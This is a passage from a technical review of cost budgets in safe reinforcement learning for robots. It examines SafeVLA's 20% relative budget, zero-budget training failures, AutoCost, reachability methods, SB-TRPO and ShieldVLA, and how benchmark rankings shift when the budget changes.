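No policy could satisfy this with a positive b, because costs are never negative. They must have meant to subtract b, since the budgets they report are positive. They also say b regulates the probability that the policy satisfies the constraint, but a limit on average cost controls this probability only loosely. With a budget of 1 or more, a robot could commit a violation in every episode and still comply.

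### The test of three fractions

Zhang and colleagues tested other fractions on ObjNav. In the first version, they started from a FLaRe cost of 12.356 and trained SafeVLA with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of it. In the final version, they use 11.5982 as the starting cost and show the results in a chart. The success rates and costs below come from the first version:

| Fraction | Budget from 12.356 | Budget from 11.5982 | Success rate | Cost |
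|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.16 | 82.2% | 1.16 |
| 20% | 2.47 | 2.32 | 86.5% | 1.85 |
| 50% | 6.18 | 5.80 | 86.8% | 5.91 |
| FLaRe, no budget | None | None | 82.2% | 12.36 |

All three policies met their budgets in the first version. If the budgets were calculated from the final version's lower starting cost, the same results would put the 10% policy slightly over its budget and the 50% policy about 2% over.

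The final version keeps 20% as "a balance" between safety and task success. The case against 50% is strong, because tightening the budget to 20% removed more than two thirds of the remaining cost and lowered success by only 0.3 percentage points, less than one of the 200 test episodes.

The case against the 10% budget is weaker. Success fell by 4.3 points, or about nine episodes out of 200, which could easily be chance. Even if the drop is real, the 10% policy succeeded as often as FLaRe with less than a tenth of its cost. Choosing 20% over 10% means accepting about 0.7 more violations per episode for at most a few more completed tasks, so someone who had to pay for the broken objects might prefer 10%.

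The test also covers only one task. Success might start to fall at a different fraction in PickUp or Fetch, so the test cannot justify using 20% for all three tasks.

### Is this common practice?

Both versions of the paper use 20%, but only the final version gives a reason for setting the budget as a fraction. In it, Zhang and colleagues call setting the budget relative to a baseline "common SafeRL practice" and write that this avoids "arbitrary absolute values". They cite the FOCOPS paper and Safety-Gymnasium.

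FOCOPS is a precedent for setting a budget as a fraction of an unconstrained policy's cost, but not for tolerating a fifth of a baseline's violations, as SafeVLA does. The running tasks in FOCOPS set the budget at 50% of an unconstrained policy's speed. A robot has to move to do its job, so this budget requires it to go slower. SafeVLA's cost counts collisions and disturbed objects, none of which the task requires, so its 20% budget is an allowance for accidents.

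Safety-Gymnasium does not support the claim. On the running tasks alone, its budget of 25 ranges from 2.6% of PPO's cost for the humanoid to 15% for Swimmer, so it cannot have been set as a fixed fraction of that cost. Ji, Borong Zhang and Yaodong Yang worked on both Safety-Gymnasium and the later SafeVLA, and they did not use a relative budget in Safety-Gymnasium.

The confusion may come from the speed limits in Safety-Gymnasium's running tasks. The main text of Ji and colleagues' paper describes the cost as the robot's speed, which would match FOCOPS, but an appendix defines it as 1 when the speed is above a limit and 0 otherwise. The results fit the appendix, because PPO-Lagrangian's HalfCheetah earned a return of 3,025 at a cost of 0.00, which would be impossible if the robot incurred a cost at every step it moved.

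Ji and colleagues do not explain in the paper how they chose the speed limits. Their results are consistent with limits set at about half of PPO's speed. The fastest HalfCheetah that stayed almost entirely under the limit earned 48% of PPO's return, and most of the safe Ants earned between 51% and 55%. This is only a guess, because return is not a perfect measure of speed.

Even if the guess is right, Safety-Gymnasium used a baseline only to define unsafe behaviour, not to decide how much of it to allow. The two uses restrict a robot differently. Suppose an unconstrained robot runs at 6 metres per second. With a speed limit of 3 metres per second and a budget of 25, it may exceed the limit on up to 25 steps per episode. If the cost is instead its speed and the budget is half the unconstrained total, it may run at 6 metres per second for half the episode and stand still for the rest, ignoring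 discounting.

### More collisions, bigger budget

Under the 20% rule, the size of SafeVLA's budget depends on how often FLaRe hits things. The table applies the rule to FLaRe's test costs and compares the results with SafeVLA's performance in the first version of the paper:

| | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe's cost | 12.356 | 7.076 | 43.364 |
| Budget at 20% | 2.47 | 1.42 | 8.67 |
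| SafeVLA's cost | 1.85 | 0.37 | 8.08 |
| Share of budget used | 75% | 26% | 93% |
| FLaRe's success rate | 82.2% | 91.2% | 60.5% |
| SafeVLA's success rate | 86.5% | 92.8% | 63.7% |

The budgets SafeVLA trained with may differ slightly from these. On ObjNav, the final version's starting cost of 11.5982 gives a budget of 2.32 instead of 2.47. In the first version, the starting cost equaled FLaRe's cost in the test houses, so the budget depended on test results. The new starting cost presumably comes from training.

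Fetch's budget is six times as large as PickUp's, although both tasks use the same robot, the same kinds of home and the same definition of a violation, and a collision does no less damage on Fetch. The budget is larger only because FLaRe collided more on that task. Almost all of FLaRe's cost on Fetch, 41.4 out of 43.4, came from the robot hitting things that could damage it.

The difference could be partly justified, because in Fetch the robot has to cross several rooms and then use its arm, which gives it more opportunities to hit something. But ObjNav also involves crossing several rooms, and its budget and PickUp's add up to only 3.9, less than half of Fetch's budget.

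FLaRe's cost also partly reflects poor task performance. Zhang and colleagues found that its high-cost episodes were much more likely to end in failure. Successful episodes had few collisions, which suggests that collisions were not a by-product of completing tasks quickly. When an unconstrained policy gets lost and keeps bumping into furniture, its cost rises, and so does the budget set for the constrained policy.

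A different baseline would have produced different budgets. Zhang and colleagues also tested SPOC models, which learn only by imitation and have no safety constraint either. Taking 20% of their costs gives:

| Baseline | ObjNav | PickUp | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 2.5 | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| SPOC-DINOv2 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| SPOC-SigLip-S | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.5 |

The two SPOC models differ in the network that processes their camera images. Both completed only 14% of Fetch episodes, yet a budget based on one would allow more than twice as many violations as a budget based on the other. With SPOC-DINOv2 as the baseline, all three tasks would have budgets between 2 and 3, and SafeVLA's cost of 8.08 on Fetch would be almost three times the budget. FLaRe is still a reasonable choice because it is the closest match to SafeVLA in training and ability, but the conclusion that SafeVLA's Fetch policy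 is within budget depends on that choice.

Whether SafeVLA stays within its budget also depends on small changes in the data. A second table in the first version gives the object cost for Fetch under the same normal conditions as 1.054 instead of 0.154. With 1.054, SafeVLA's total cost is 8.98, which is over the budget of 8.67.

### How the fraction shapes the headline result

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA improved safety by an average of 83.58% compared with FLaRe. This matches the reduction in total cost over the three tasks, from 62.80 to 10.31. The Fetch task strongly influences the result because it accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total cost.

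A policy that used exactly its 20% budget on every task would have cut cost by 80%, so most of the 83.58% reduction was a target set before training. In the ObjNav test, the policies with budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% cut FLaRe's cost by 91%, 85% and 52%, each close to the minimum reduction its budget required.

Meeting such a target is still an achievement, particularly without losing task success. FLaRe-RS, a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, reduced its ObjNav cost only to 4.8, and its success rate fell to 75%. But the percentage reduction in cost should not be used to compare SafeVLA with a method trained to a different fraction of the unconstrained cost. A method with a 10% budget could report a larger reduction simply because its designers set a lower budget.

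In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also tested each task under four changes that made the room's lighting, colours or materials unfamiliar. In 7 of the 12 tests, including all four on ObjNav, the average cost was above the budget of 20% of FLaRe's normal test cost. With unfamiliar colours, the cost on Fetch rose to 15.3. Success rates fell by a few points at most, so a user who monitored only task success would hardly notice the change.

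It is unclear which budget should apply in these rooms. If FLaRe also collides more there, a budget set at 20% of its new cost would be higher, and SafeVLA might meet it. A relative budget can therefore become looser as conditions get more difficult, though people living in such rooms would presumably want the original limit.

### The argument over relative budgets

The best argument for a relative budget is that it always requires a change in behaviour, because any fraction below 1 puts the budget under the baseline's cost, as long as that cost is above zero. A fixed budget of 25 would have no effect on SafeVLA's ObjNav and PickUp tasks, where FLaRe already has a cost below 13. On the FOCOPS running tasks, the same budget would happen to suit Swimmer, where half of PPO's cost is 24.5, but HalfCheetah would have to slow to only 0.25 metres per second.

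Relative budgets also avoid a weakness in Safety Gym's scoring formula, which gives extreme scores if the baseline's cost is close to the budget or below it. Replacing d with f × J_ref turns the formula into

normalised violation = max(0, J_C/J_ref − f) / (1 − f)

The score now depends only on the ratio of the policy's cost to the baseline's. With f = 0.2, a policy with 60% of the baseline's cost scores 0.5 on every task, whether the baseline's cost is 7 or 960.

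However, a budget below the baseline's cost does not necessarily force a trade-off between safety and reward, because a better policy may avoid most violations without losing reward. SafeVLA used only 26% of its PickUp budget and had a higher success rate than FLaRe on all three tasks. It probably could have met a stricter budget, at least on PickUp.

The second argument for a relative budget is that it adapts to the task. If a researcher doubles the length of episodes or changes the units of cost, the baseline's cost changes by about the same factor, and so does the budget. This is an advantage over a fixed budget, which can become ten times as strict when the units change. But a relative budget also adapts to things that should not affect it, such as a clumsy baseline. The 20% rule, applied to Ji and colleagues' PPO results, would allow 6.5 unsafe steps for Doggo pushing a box and 192 for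 the running humanoid. The humanoid could break its speed limit for almost a fifth of the episode, even though several algorithms stayed under the limit nearly all the time on the same task.

The baseline's measured cost varies between sources, which weakens another argument for the rule, that it is reproducible because anyone can train the baseline and repeat the calculation. The two versions of SafeVLA report ObjNav costs for FLaRe that differ by 6%. PPO's cost on Car's level 1 push task is nearly three times as high in Safety-Gymnasium as in Safety Gym, which would raise a budget set at 20% of that cost from 12 to 36. Researchers who want to repeat the FOCOPS experiments are better off copying the budgets from the paper's table than training PPO again, but they are then using fixed numbers instead of the rule.

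The recipe does not remove arbitrariness either. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid arbitrary absolute values, but 20% is also an arbitrary choice. On ObjNav, the fractions they tested correspond to budgets between about 1.2 and 6.2, and the recipe gives no way to choose among them. Their test helps by showing how much each budget reduces success, but a test of several absolute budgets would have given the same information.

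A more basic objection is that a relative budget measures improvement over a baseline, whereas safety depends on how much harm remains. If a household robot hits things 8 times per errand, the fact that its predecessor hit them 43 times does not make it safe. The rule also gives researchers an incentive to choose a bad baseline, which makes the budget easier to meet and the improvement look larger. If the next team used SafeVLA as its baseline and set the budget at 20% of SafeVLA's ObjNav cost, the tolerable number of collisions would drop from 2.5 to 0.37, even though the home, the robot and the damage a collision does had not changed.

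A relative budget would be more informative about safety if people already accepted the baseline's risk. If a warehouse operator had run a robot for years and considered its accident rate tolerable, a budget of 20% of that rate would be a meaningful requirement for its replacement. FLaRe and the PPO runners are research baselines, and nobody has argued that their behaviour is acceptable in a real home or workplace.

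For comparing algorithms, these objections matter less, and FOCOPS's experiments show that half of an unconstrained policy's speed is demanding enough to separate good methods from bad ones. If researchers also want to claim that a robot is safe, they could combine the fraction with a fixed ceiling:

d = min(f × J_ref, d_max)

The fraction would ensure that the robot improves on its baseline, and the ceiling would prevent the budget from being large when the baseline collides often. With a ceiling of 2, Fetch's budget would fall from 8.7 to 2 and PickUp's would stay at 1.4. Someone would still have to choose the ceiling, d_max, by working out how many violations a household can tolerate, which neither the FOCOPS paper nor SafeVLA attempts.

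## Should the budget be zero or a small positive number?

For some violations, such as hitting a person, the natural budget is zero. If a robot arm works beside a packer in a warehouse, nobody would agree to let it hit the packer 25 times per shift, or even once per shift on average.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for costs such as wear or battery use, where the total matters, but argue for a budget of zero when any violation means catastrophic failure. In that case, they say, no amount is acceptable, and a positive threshold turns a safety requirement into another setting to tune. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of success may not be enough.

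A budget of zero also rules out policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a disastrous episode. Costs are never negative, so the average can be exactly zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. In principle, researchers could therefore get strict safety from ordinary algorithms by changing the budget from 25 to 0, but this rarely works in experiments.

### Why the multiplier can only rise

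The Lagrangian update lowers λ when measured cost is below the budget. At d = 0 that can never happen, and the plain update becomes

λ ← λ + ηJ_C

With a step size of η = 0.035 and a cost of 2 per episode, λ rises by 0.07 at every update. The reward's share of the training score is 1/(1 + λ), so it shrinks towards zero. If λ starts at 0.001 and cost stays at 2, the numbers are:

| Updates | λ | Reward's share of the score |
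|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 59% |
| 100 | 7.0 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 1.4% |

In a real run, cost usually falls as λ grows, so λ rises more slowly than this, but with a budget of zero it never comes back down. If the robot stops violating the constraint after 100 updates, λ stays at 7 for the rest of training, and an error in an action's predicted cost counts seven times as much as an equal error in its predicted reward. With a budget of 2, λ would stop rising once cost reached 2, and would fall by 0.035 per update if cost dropped to 1.

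The Adam optimiser in SafePO changes how fast λ rises but does not make it fall. Its steps stay close to 0.035 for any steady cost, so λ would reach about 35 after 1,000 updates whether the robot averaged 2 unsafe steps per episode or 0.2. Wagner and colleagues conclude that results at a zero budget depend heavily on the starting value of λ. A small starting value can permit unsafe behaviour, and a large one can make the policy permanently overcautious.

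A budget of exactly zero may also be impossible to meet during training. The policies in these experiments add Gaussian noise to their actions to explore. A robot that moves partly at random always has some chance of entering a hazard within reach, so its true expected cost is above zero, and λ will rise again whenever a batch contains a violation.

CPO has no slowly changing multiplier, but if it can't find a zero-cost policy close to the current one, it switches to a recovery step that reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues show how this can fail in a small example where entering a second state earns a reward, but one of the two actions available there can lead to a cost. The best policy enters the second state and picks the safe action. CPO never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start, because staying out also lowers the cost. A household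 robot trained this way might learn to avoid the kitchen instead of moving safely in it.

### AutoCost and the search for a better cost function

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with cost budgets of 0.5 and 0. Both algorithms brought their average cost down to 0.5 when that was the budget, but with a budget of 0 they still had violations after training converged.

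The researchers then tried limits below zero. At −0.1, CPO came close to zero violations, and at −1 it reached zero, but its return dropped sharply. No policy can meet a negative limit, so CPO uses all its updates to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

He et al. traced the failure to the cost function. In their hazard tasks, the cost is how deep the robot is inside a hazard and zero everywhere outside, so a robot one centimetre from the edge gets the same signal as one on the other side of the room. They added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with a good return, while CPO reached zero but performed badly at the task. When they also gave credit for moving away, both algorithms failed, because a robot could offset a violation by retreating afterwards.

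Since no hand-written cost worked well for both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. AutoCost adds an extra cost to the original one and computes it with a tiny neural network of 41 parameters, which receives readings only from the sensors that detect hazards or obstacles. The search goes as follows:

1. Generate 50 random versions of the network.
2. Train CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with each version, and measure the original cost of the resulting policies.
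3. Keep the five versions with the fewest violations. If more than five reach zero, keep those with the highest returns.
4. Make altered copies of the survivors by adding noise to their parameters or rescaling them, and repeat from step 2.

Each round takes 100 training runs. He and colleagues ran the search on one task, in which the Point robot drives to goals among hazards. They then tested the best cost function on other tasks, with the budget still at zero. In these tests, robots drove to goals or pushed a box, with hazards or solid pillars to avoid. Both algorithms reached zero violations in all four of the Point robot's environments, and also with the Car robot. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero, but CPO never learned the task. Returns were generally lower than without the extra cost.

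AutoCost's new cost function creates a safety margin by penalizing the robot for being next to a hazard. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also led to zero violations, but with a lower return. Even with AutoCost's function, both algorithms still exceeded the zero budget on the combined cost, but they now did so in the margin, where it did no harm. AutoCost therefore made it safe to exceed the budget, but didn't enable the algorithms to meet a budget of zero.

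*GUARD* also set the budget to zero for every safe algorithm, and CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching zero violations. Zhao and Liu worked on both projects, so this is not fully independent confirmation. Wagner and colleagues, a separate group, found the same problem using SafePO's implementations.

### Limiting every episode instead of the average

One alternative is an almost-sure constraint, which requires cost to stay within the budget in every episode, with probability one. Sootla and colleagues enforce it by giving the policy a running count of its remaining budget:

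z₀ = 1, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ/d

If the budget d is 20 and the robot has had 15 unsafe steps, z, the fraction of the budget left, is 0.25. Once z falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the normal task score at every later step. Because the policy receives z as an input, it can take a shortcut early in an episode and become more careful as its budget runs out, which an ordinary policy cannot do.

Sootla and colleagues modified PPO, TRPO and a third algorithm, SAC, in this way and tested them on a task where a robot swings up a pendulum. All three stayed within a budget of 30 in every test episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some. In Safety Gym, a few episodes went over budget even with this modification. The guarantee holds in theory for an infinite penalty, but the experiments need a finite one, and very large penalties caused numerical problems.

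Sootla and colleagues set the budget in the Safety Gym test to 20 because that was the average cost of an unconstrained policy. A limit of 20 on the average cost would have required no improvement, but they applied the limit to every episode, so the algorithm had to eliminate all episodes with a cost above 20.

An almost-sure constraint must hold with probability one rather than on average, but its budget can still be positive. The main results in these experiments used budgets from 10 to 40. The code divides by the budget, d, so it would fail at d = 0. Without the division, the remaining budget would start at zero and turn negative at the first violation, so the policy would get no earlier signal that a violation was near.

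When no policy can achieve zero cost, the useful quantity is the smallest budget that some policy can meet. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Castellano and colleagues worked out this minimum in 2022 for a class of problems in which damage either happens or doesn't, and showed how much data an algorithm needs to learn it.

### Learning where safety is still possible

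Reachability methods replace the sum of costs with the worst future violation. Suppose the braking car in Ma and colleagues' example travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop, so at 8 metres from a wall its cost is still zero, but its safety value already reflects the unavoidable crash. These methods aim to keep the robot inside the largest feasible set, which contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever.

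Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, learn this set from experience. They start with a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the constraint and zero or negative when it doesn't. For a drone that must stay below 1.5 metres, h could be its height minus 1.5. The safety value V(s) is the highest h that the robot will ever reach from s under its current policy, and it satisfies

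V(s) = max{h(s), V(s′)}

where s′ is the next state. A neural network can learn V from this relation, much as other networks learn to predict reward. Training then maximises return while requiring V(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state from which safety is possible.

This formulation has no cost budget to choose, although someone still has to set the physical limit inside h. The multiplier can also fall as well as rise, because h measures distance from the limit and V is therefore negative when the robot has room to spare. Yu and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each state and cap it, because it would otherwise grow without end in states where a violation is already inevitable.

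With the reachability method, a simulated drone learned to follow a circle without violating its height limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres. It tracked the circle closely wherever those limits allowed. A competing method based on a hand-designed safety function also had no violations, but its drone only flew back and forth horizontally. On three Safety Gym tasks, the reachability method had the lowest violation rate of the algorithms compared. It had more violations early in training because it learns where the boundary is by exploring it.

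The main weakness of this approach is that Yu and colleagues assume the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), lists the same assumption for most methods that learn without a model of the robot. Older methods can handle disturbances by planning for the worst case, but they have worked in practice only on systems with up to six state variables, and such planning can make a robot far too cautious. For example, if a gust of wind could always push a drone over the limit, a strict worst-case rule would leave it no safe state to fly in.

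*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines the two ideas. Inside the feasible set, its method maximises return and requires the discounted sum of costs to be zero. Outside the set, where some cost is unavoidable, the method tries to bring the robot back with as little total violation as possible.

### SB-TRPO

SB-TRPO, by Wagner and colleagues, keeps the ordinary cost function but needs no budget. At each update, the algorithm estimates the largest cost reduction it could get from a small change to the policy. It then requires a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Requiring 100% would turn the algorithm into CPO. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version converges to the lowest possible cost and the best return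 available at that cost.

They compared it with ten other algorithms, all with a budget of zero. These are some of the results for the Point robot on Safety-Gymnasium's level 2 goal task:

| Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |

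SB-TRPO offers the best compromise here, but almost a third of its episodes had a violation, and those episodes averaged about 56 units of cost. The same policy would count as safe under the usual budget of 25, because its average cost over all episodes is below that. It did much better on easier tasks, with no violations in 99% of episodes when Car drove around a circle and in nearly all episodes when the one-legged Hopper ran under a speed limit.

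Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the other algorithms with a budget of 15. On a speed-limited swimming task, the share of episodes without a violation fell to 1% or less for all four, from as high as 99% for CPO, because the policies committed violations that the budget allowed. The researchers conclude from results like these that a positive budget makes policies less safe without a matching gain in reward.

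Their results for Car driving around a circle do not fully support this. They measure "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. When the budget rose from 0 to 15, CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, and that of C-TRPO, a related algorithm, rose from 0.54 to 11. SB-TRPO scored 7.5. The share of episodes without a violation fell to 54% for CPO and 69% for C-TRPO, so neither policy would be acceptable near people. But the positive budget let both algorithms learn to circle, which they had barely done at a budget of zero.

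### ShieldVLA

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) applies reachability to vision-language-action policies. A robot running such a policy sees only camera images, so nothing directly measures its distance from danger. ShieldVLA estimates this distance with a separate vision-language model that rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A simple statistical model converts the weighted ratings into a safety margin, using only a record of whether each episode was safe or unsafe.

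A second network, the safety critic, learns to predict the worst margin ahead. During training, if the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, the policy learns from reward alone. Otherwise, it learns only to improve the predicted margin. After training, the policy runs without the critic or the image ratings.

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA lowers cost by 57% on average. The comparison is with SafeVLA alone, over five simulated environments. Their results table gives the following costs, and their list of settings gives the budgets:

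| Environment | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA | Cut against SafeVLA | ShieldVLA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car) | 2.66 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 51% | 3.0 |
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 14.6 | 12.1 | 6.90 | 53% | 3.0 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav (household) | 1.82 | 1.22 | 1.44 | 21% | 2.32 |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch (household) | 8.98 | 6.34 | 5.50 | 39% | 8.67 |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 13.4 | 6.8 | 3.50 | 74% | 2.0 |

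Neither averaging the five cuts, which gives 47%, nor adding up the costs before comparing them, which gives 55%, reproduces the 57%. ShieldVLA's average cut is only about 17% when compared with VisionCBF, an earlier method that Tayal helped to develop, and its cost on household navigation is higher than VisionCBF's. However, VisionCBF completed far fewer tasks. ShieldVLA had a higher success rate than both other methods in every environment, and its average lead over SafeVLA was 13 percentage points.

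Success in these tests requires reaching the goal without any violation. ShieldVLA succeeded in 32% to 68% of episodes, depending on the environment.

ShieldVLA was designed to replace averaged costs, but it also has a positive cost budget. When average cost exceeds the budget, training pushes harder towards safety in the situations that the critic has marked as unsafe. The two household budgets, 2.32 and 8.67, are 20% of FLaRe's cost, following the rule that SafeVLA introduced, so they depend on how often the robot hit furniture under FLaRe, an older method. On TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach, ShieldVLA's test cost exceeded its budget.

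The critic's threshold may matter more than the budget. It sets how much predicted margin a situation needs before training treats it as safe. On Dubins-VL, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cut cost from 4.24 to 0.08, while success fell only from 42% to 41%.

### When a small positive budget is defensible

A noisy cost signal is one good reason for a budget above zero. Suppose a collision detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps. A perfectly safe robot would then have an average cost of 0.6 over a 600-step episode. With a budget of zero, the multiplier would keep rising because of the false alarms, and the robot could lower its cost only by avoiding whatever triggers them. A budget of 0.6 would cover the false alarms, but the designer would first have to measure how often they occur, and also check that the robot doesn't learn to avoid them and use the budget for real collisions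 instead.

Signals from vision-language models can be much noisier than this. In Tayal and Nambi's test on household navigation, their image ratings correctly ranked a frame from an unsafe episode against one from a safe episode about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the error comes from the labels, because most frames in an unsafe episode show nothing dangerous. Even so, requiring zero cost on such a signal would be very different from requiring zero collisions.

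Harmless contact is a weaker reason for a positive budget. A household robot may brush against a curtain or nudge a chair, and either would exceed a budget of zero if every contact counted as a cost. But if a sensor can distinguish a nudge from a blow, the designer can raise the force limit in the cost function so that only blows count, and keep the budget at zero. Harmless contact justifies a positive budget only when the robot cannot distinguish the two, and that budget then permits some blows too.

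A positive budget makes the most sense when the cost marks closeness to danger instead of damage. On Dubins-VL, each step adds a cost of 1 if the car is closer to an obstacle than a set clearance, even if it touches nothing. The car may need a few such steps to get through a narrow gap. AutoCost's results support such a budget, since its robots kept entering the margin around hazards while staying out of the hazards themselves. The margin has to be wide enough for the robot to stop or turn, and contact needs a separate limit of zero.

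Three dangers from the benchmarks show how the answer depends on the event:

- **Hazard zones.** The right budget depends on what the zone represents. If it represents the floor near a staircase, a small positive budget is reasonable. If it represents the staircase, the budget should be zero and the episode should end at the first step inside.
- **Vases.** Touching a vase usually does no harm, so a budget for touches is defensible. Breaking one has a price, and an owner might accept a low rate. It would have to be very low, because a robot that breaks 0.01 vases per errand and runs ten errands a day breaks one every ten days.
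- **Dangerous equipment.** No quota is defensible for knocking over a gas canister. SafeVLA nevertheless adds this to the same total as bumps against furniture, so a robot could spend its whole Fetch budget of 8.67 on the canister.

Weighting the events does not solve the canister problem. ShieldVLA's household ratings give contact with a dangerous object a weight of 5 and a collision with something out of view a weight of 2, so two dangerous contacts still count the same as five collisions with things out of view. Separate costs for the canister and the furniture, with a zero budget for the first and a positive budget for the second, would prevent this trade. The zero budget would bring back the problem with the multiplier, so the canister might also need protection that doesn't depend on training. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment even to SB-TRPO.

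### What zero violations in a test can show

Suppose a robot completes n test episodes without a violation. If its true chance of a violation per episode is p, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that still gives a clean test at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. This is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. After 300 clean episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A robot with that rate, running ten errands a day, would have about 36 errands with a violation each year.

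The tests in these papers are mostly smaller. Sootla and colleagues evaluated each policy on 100 episodes, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 3% even for a policy with no violations. Tayal and Nambi used 200 episodes, which would have given a bound of 1.5% if there had been no violations. To show that a robot violates a constraint in fewer than one episode in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

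The formula also assumes that episodes are independent and resemble the conditions the robot will meet in use. Running the same 20 room layouts 15 times each does not provide 300 independent tests. Pooling 60 episodes from each of five training runs doesn't either, if the goal is to certify one of the five policies, because that policy has only 60 clean episodes, which give a bound of 5%.

The same limit applies during training. Wagner and colleagues collect 20,000 steps per update, which is 20 full-length episodes in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks. If a policy violates the constraint in 1% of episodes, about 82% of its batches would contain no violations. In those updates, the measured cost is zero and the algorithm has no violation to learn from.

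## How much do results change when the budget changes?

A new cost budget can change a published result in two ways. If researchers train with it, they get different policies. If they only use it to judge policies they have already trained, it can still change which method ranks first.

The second effect follows from the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues, which ranks every agent over the budget below every agent within it. An agent within the budget beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate over training and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule does not rank them. Spoor and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the method with the highest return within the budget wins.

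They trained three methods to stay within a budget of 25 on the Point robot's level 1 goal task:

| Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 23.80 | 25.48 |
| Multiplier with the usual gradient update | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| Multiplier with a PID controller | 24.73 | 30.84 |

All three methods exceed the budget, so none of them wins. With the same policies, the fixed multiplier would win if the budget were 25.5, because it would be the only method within it, and the PID method would win if the budget were 31. The fixed multiplier exceeded the budget by only 0.48, well within the standard deviation of 1.82 across its runs.

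### Measuring strictness by slope

To find out how a budget affects training, researchers have to retrain at each value. Spoor and colleagues (October 2025, revised March 2026) did this on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, the Point robot drives to goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives around a circle. In the other four, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run under a speed limit.

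They first mapped the trade-off in each task without setting any budget:

1. Choose one of 25 values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10, and keep it fixed for 35 million steps of training.
2. Average the return and the cost over the last 5% of training.
3. Repeat with ten random seeds and average the results.
4. Do the same for the other 24 values, and plot return against cost.

The resulting curve estimates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both return and cost. The researchers then trained the three methods at two budgets per task. In total, they did 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours.

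The slope of the frontier, dR/dC, measures how strict a budget is. Suppose the best possible return is 30 at a cost of 20, and 20 at a cost of 10. The slope between these points is 1, so the robot loses one unit of return for each unsafe step it gives up. If the best return at a cost of 10 were 29 instead, the slope would be 0.1, and a designer could halve the budget with almost no loss of return.

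In theory, the multiplier λ also gives the slope of return against the cost budget. Training with a fixed λ maximises R − λC, which peaks where one more unit of cost brings λ more return. Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients of reward and cost to the same size, so we can't read the slope directly from their values of λ.

The shape of the frontier depends on the task. On the circle task, it is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above that. On the button task, the slope is roughly the same everywhere. On Hopper, the frontier is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. The common budget of 25 is therefore close to a bend on the circle task and Hopper, where lowering the budget slightly can change results much more than raising it by the same amount.

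### Two budgets on eight tasks

The table gives the return of the gradient-updated method at both budgets, and the winner at each:

| Task | Budgets | Return at each | Winner at the lower budget | Winner at the higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 and 41.8 | Fixed | PID |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.62 and 22.83 | Gradient | None |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.47 and 5.59 | Gradient | PID |
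| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.59 and 4.38 | Gradient | PID |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 and 1,683 | Gradient | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 and 400 | 3,128 and 3,400 | Gradient | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 and 2,940 | PID | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 and 2,727 | PID | Gradient |

Walker2d is the only task where the same method wins at both budgets. On the first four tasks, testing at a budget of 10 would mostly favor the gradient update, while testing at 25 would mostly favor the PID controller.

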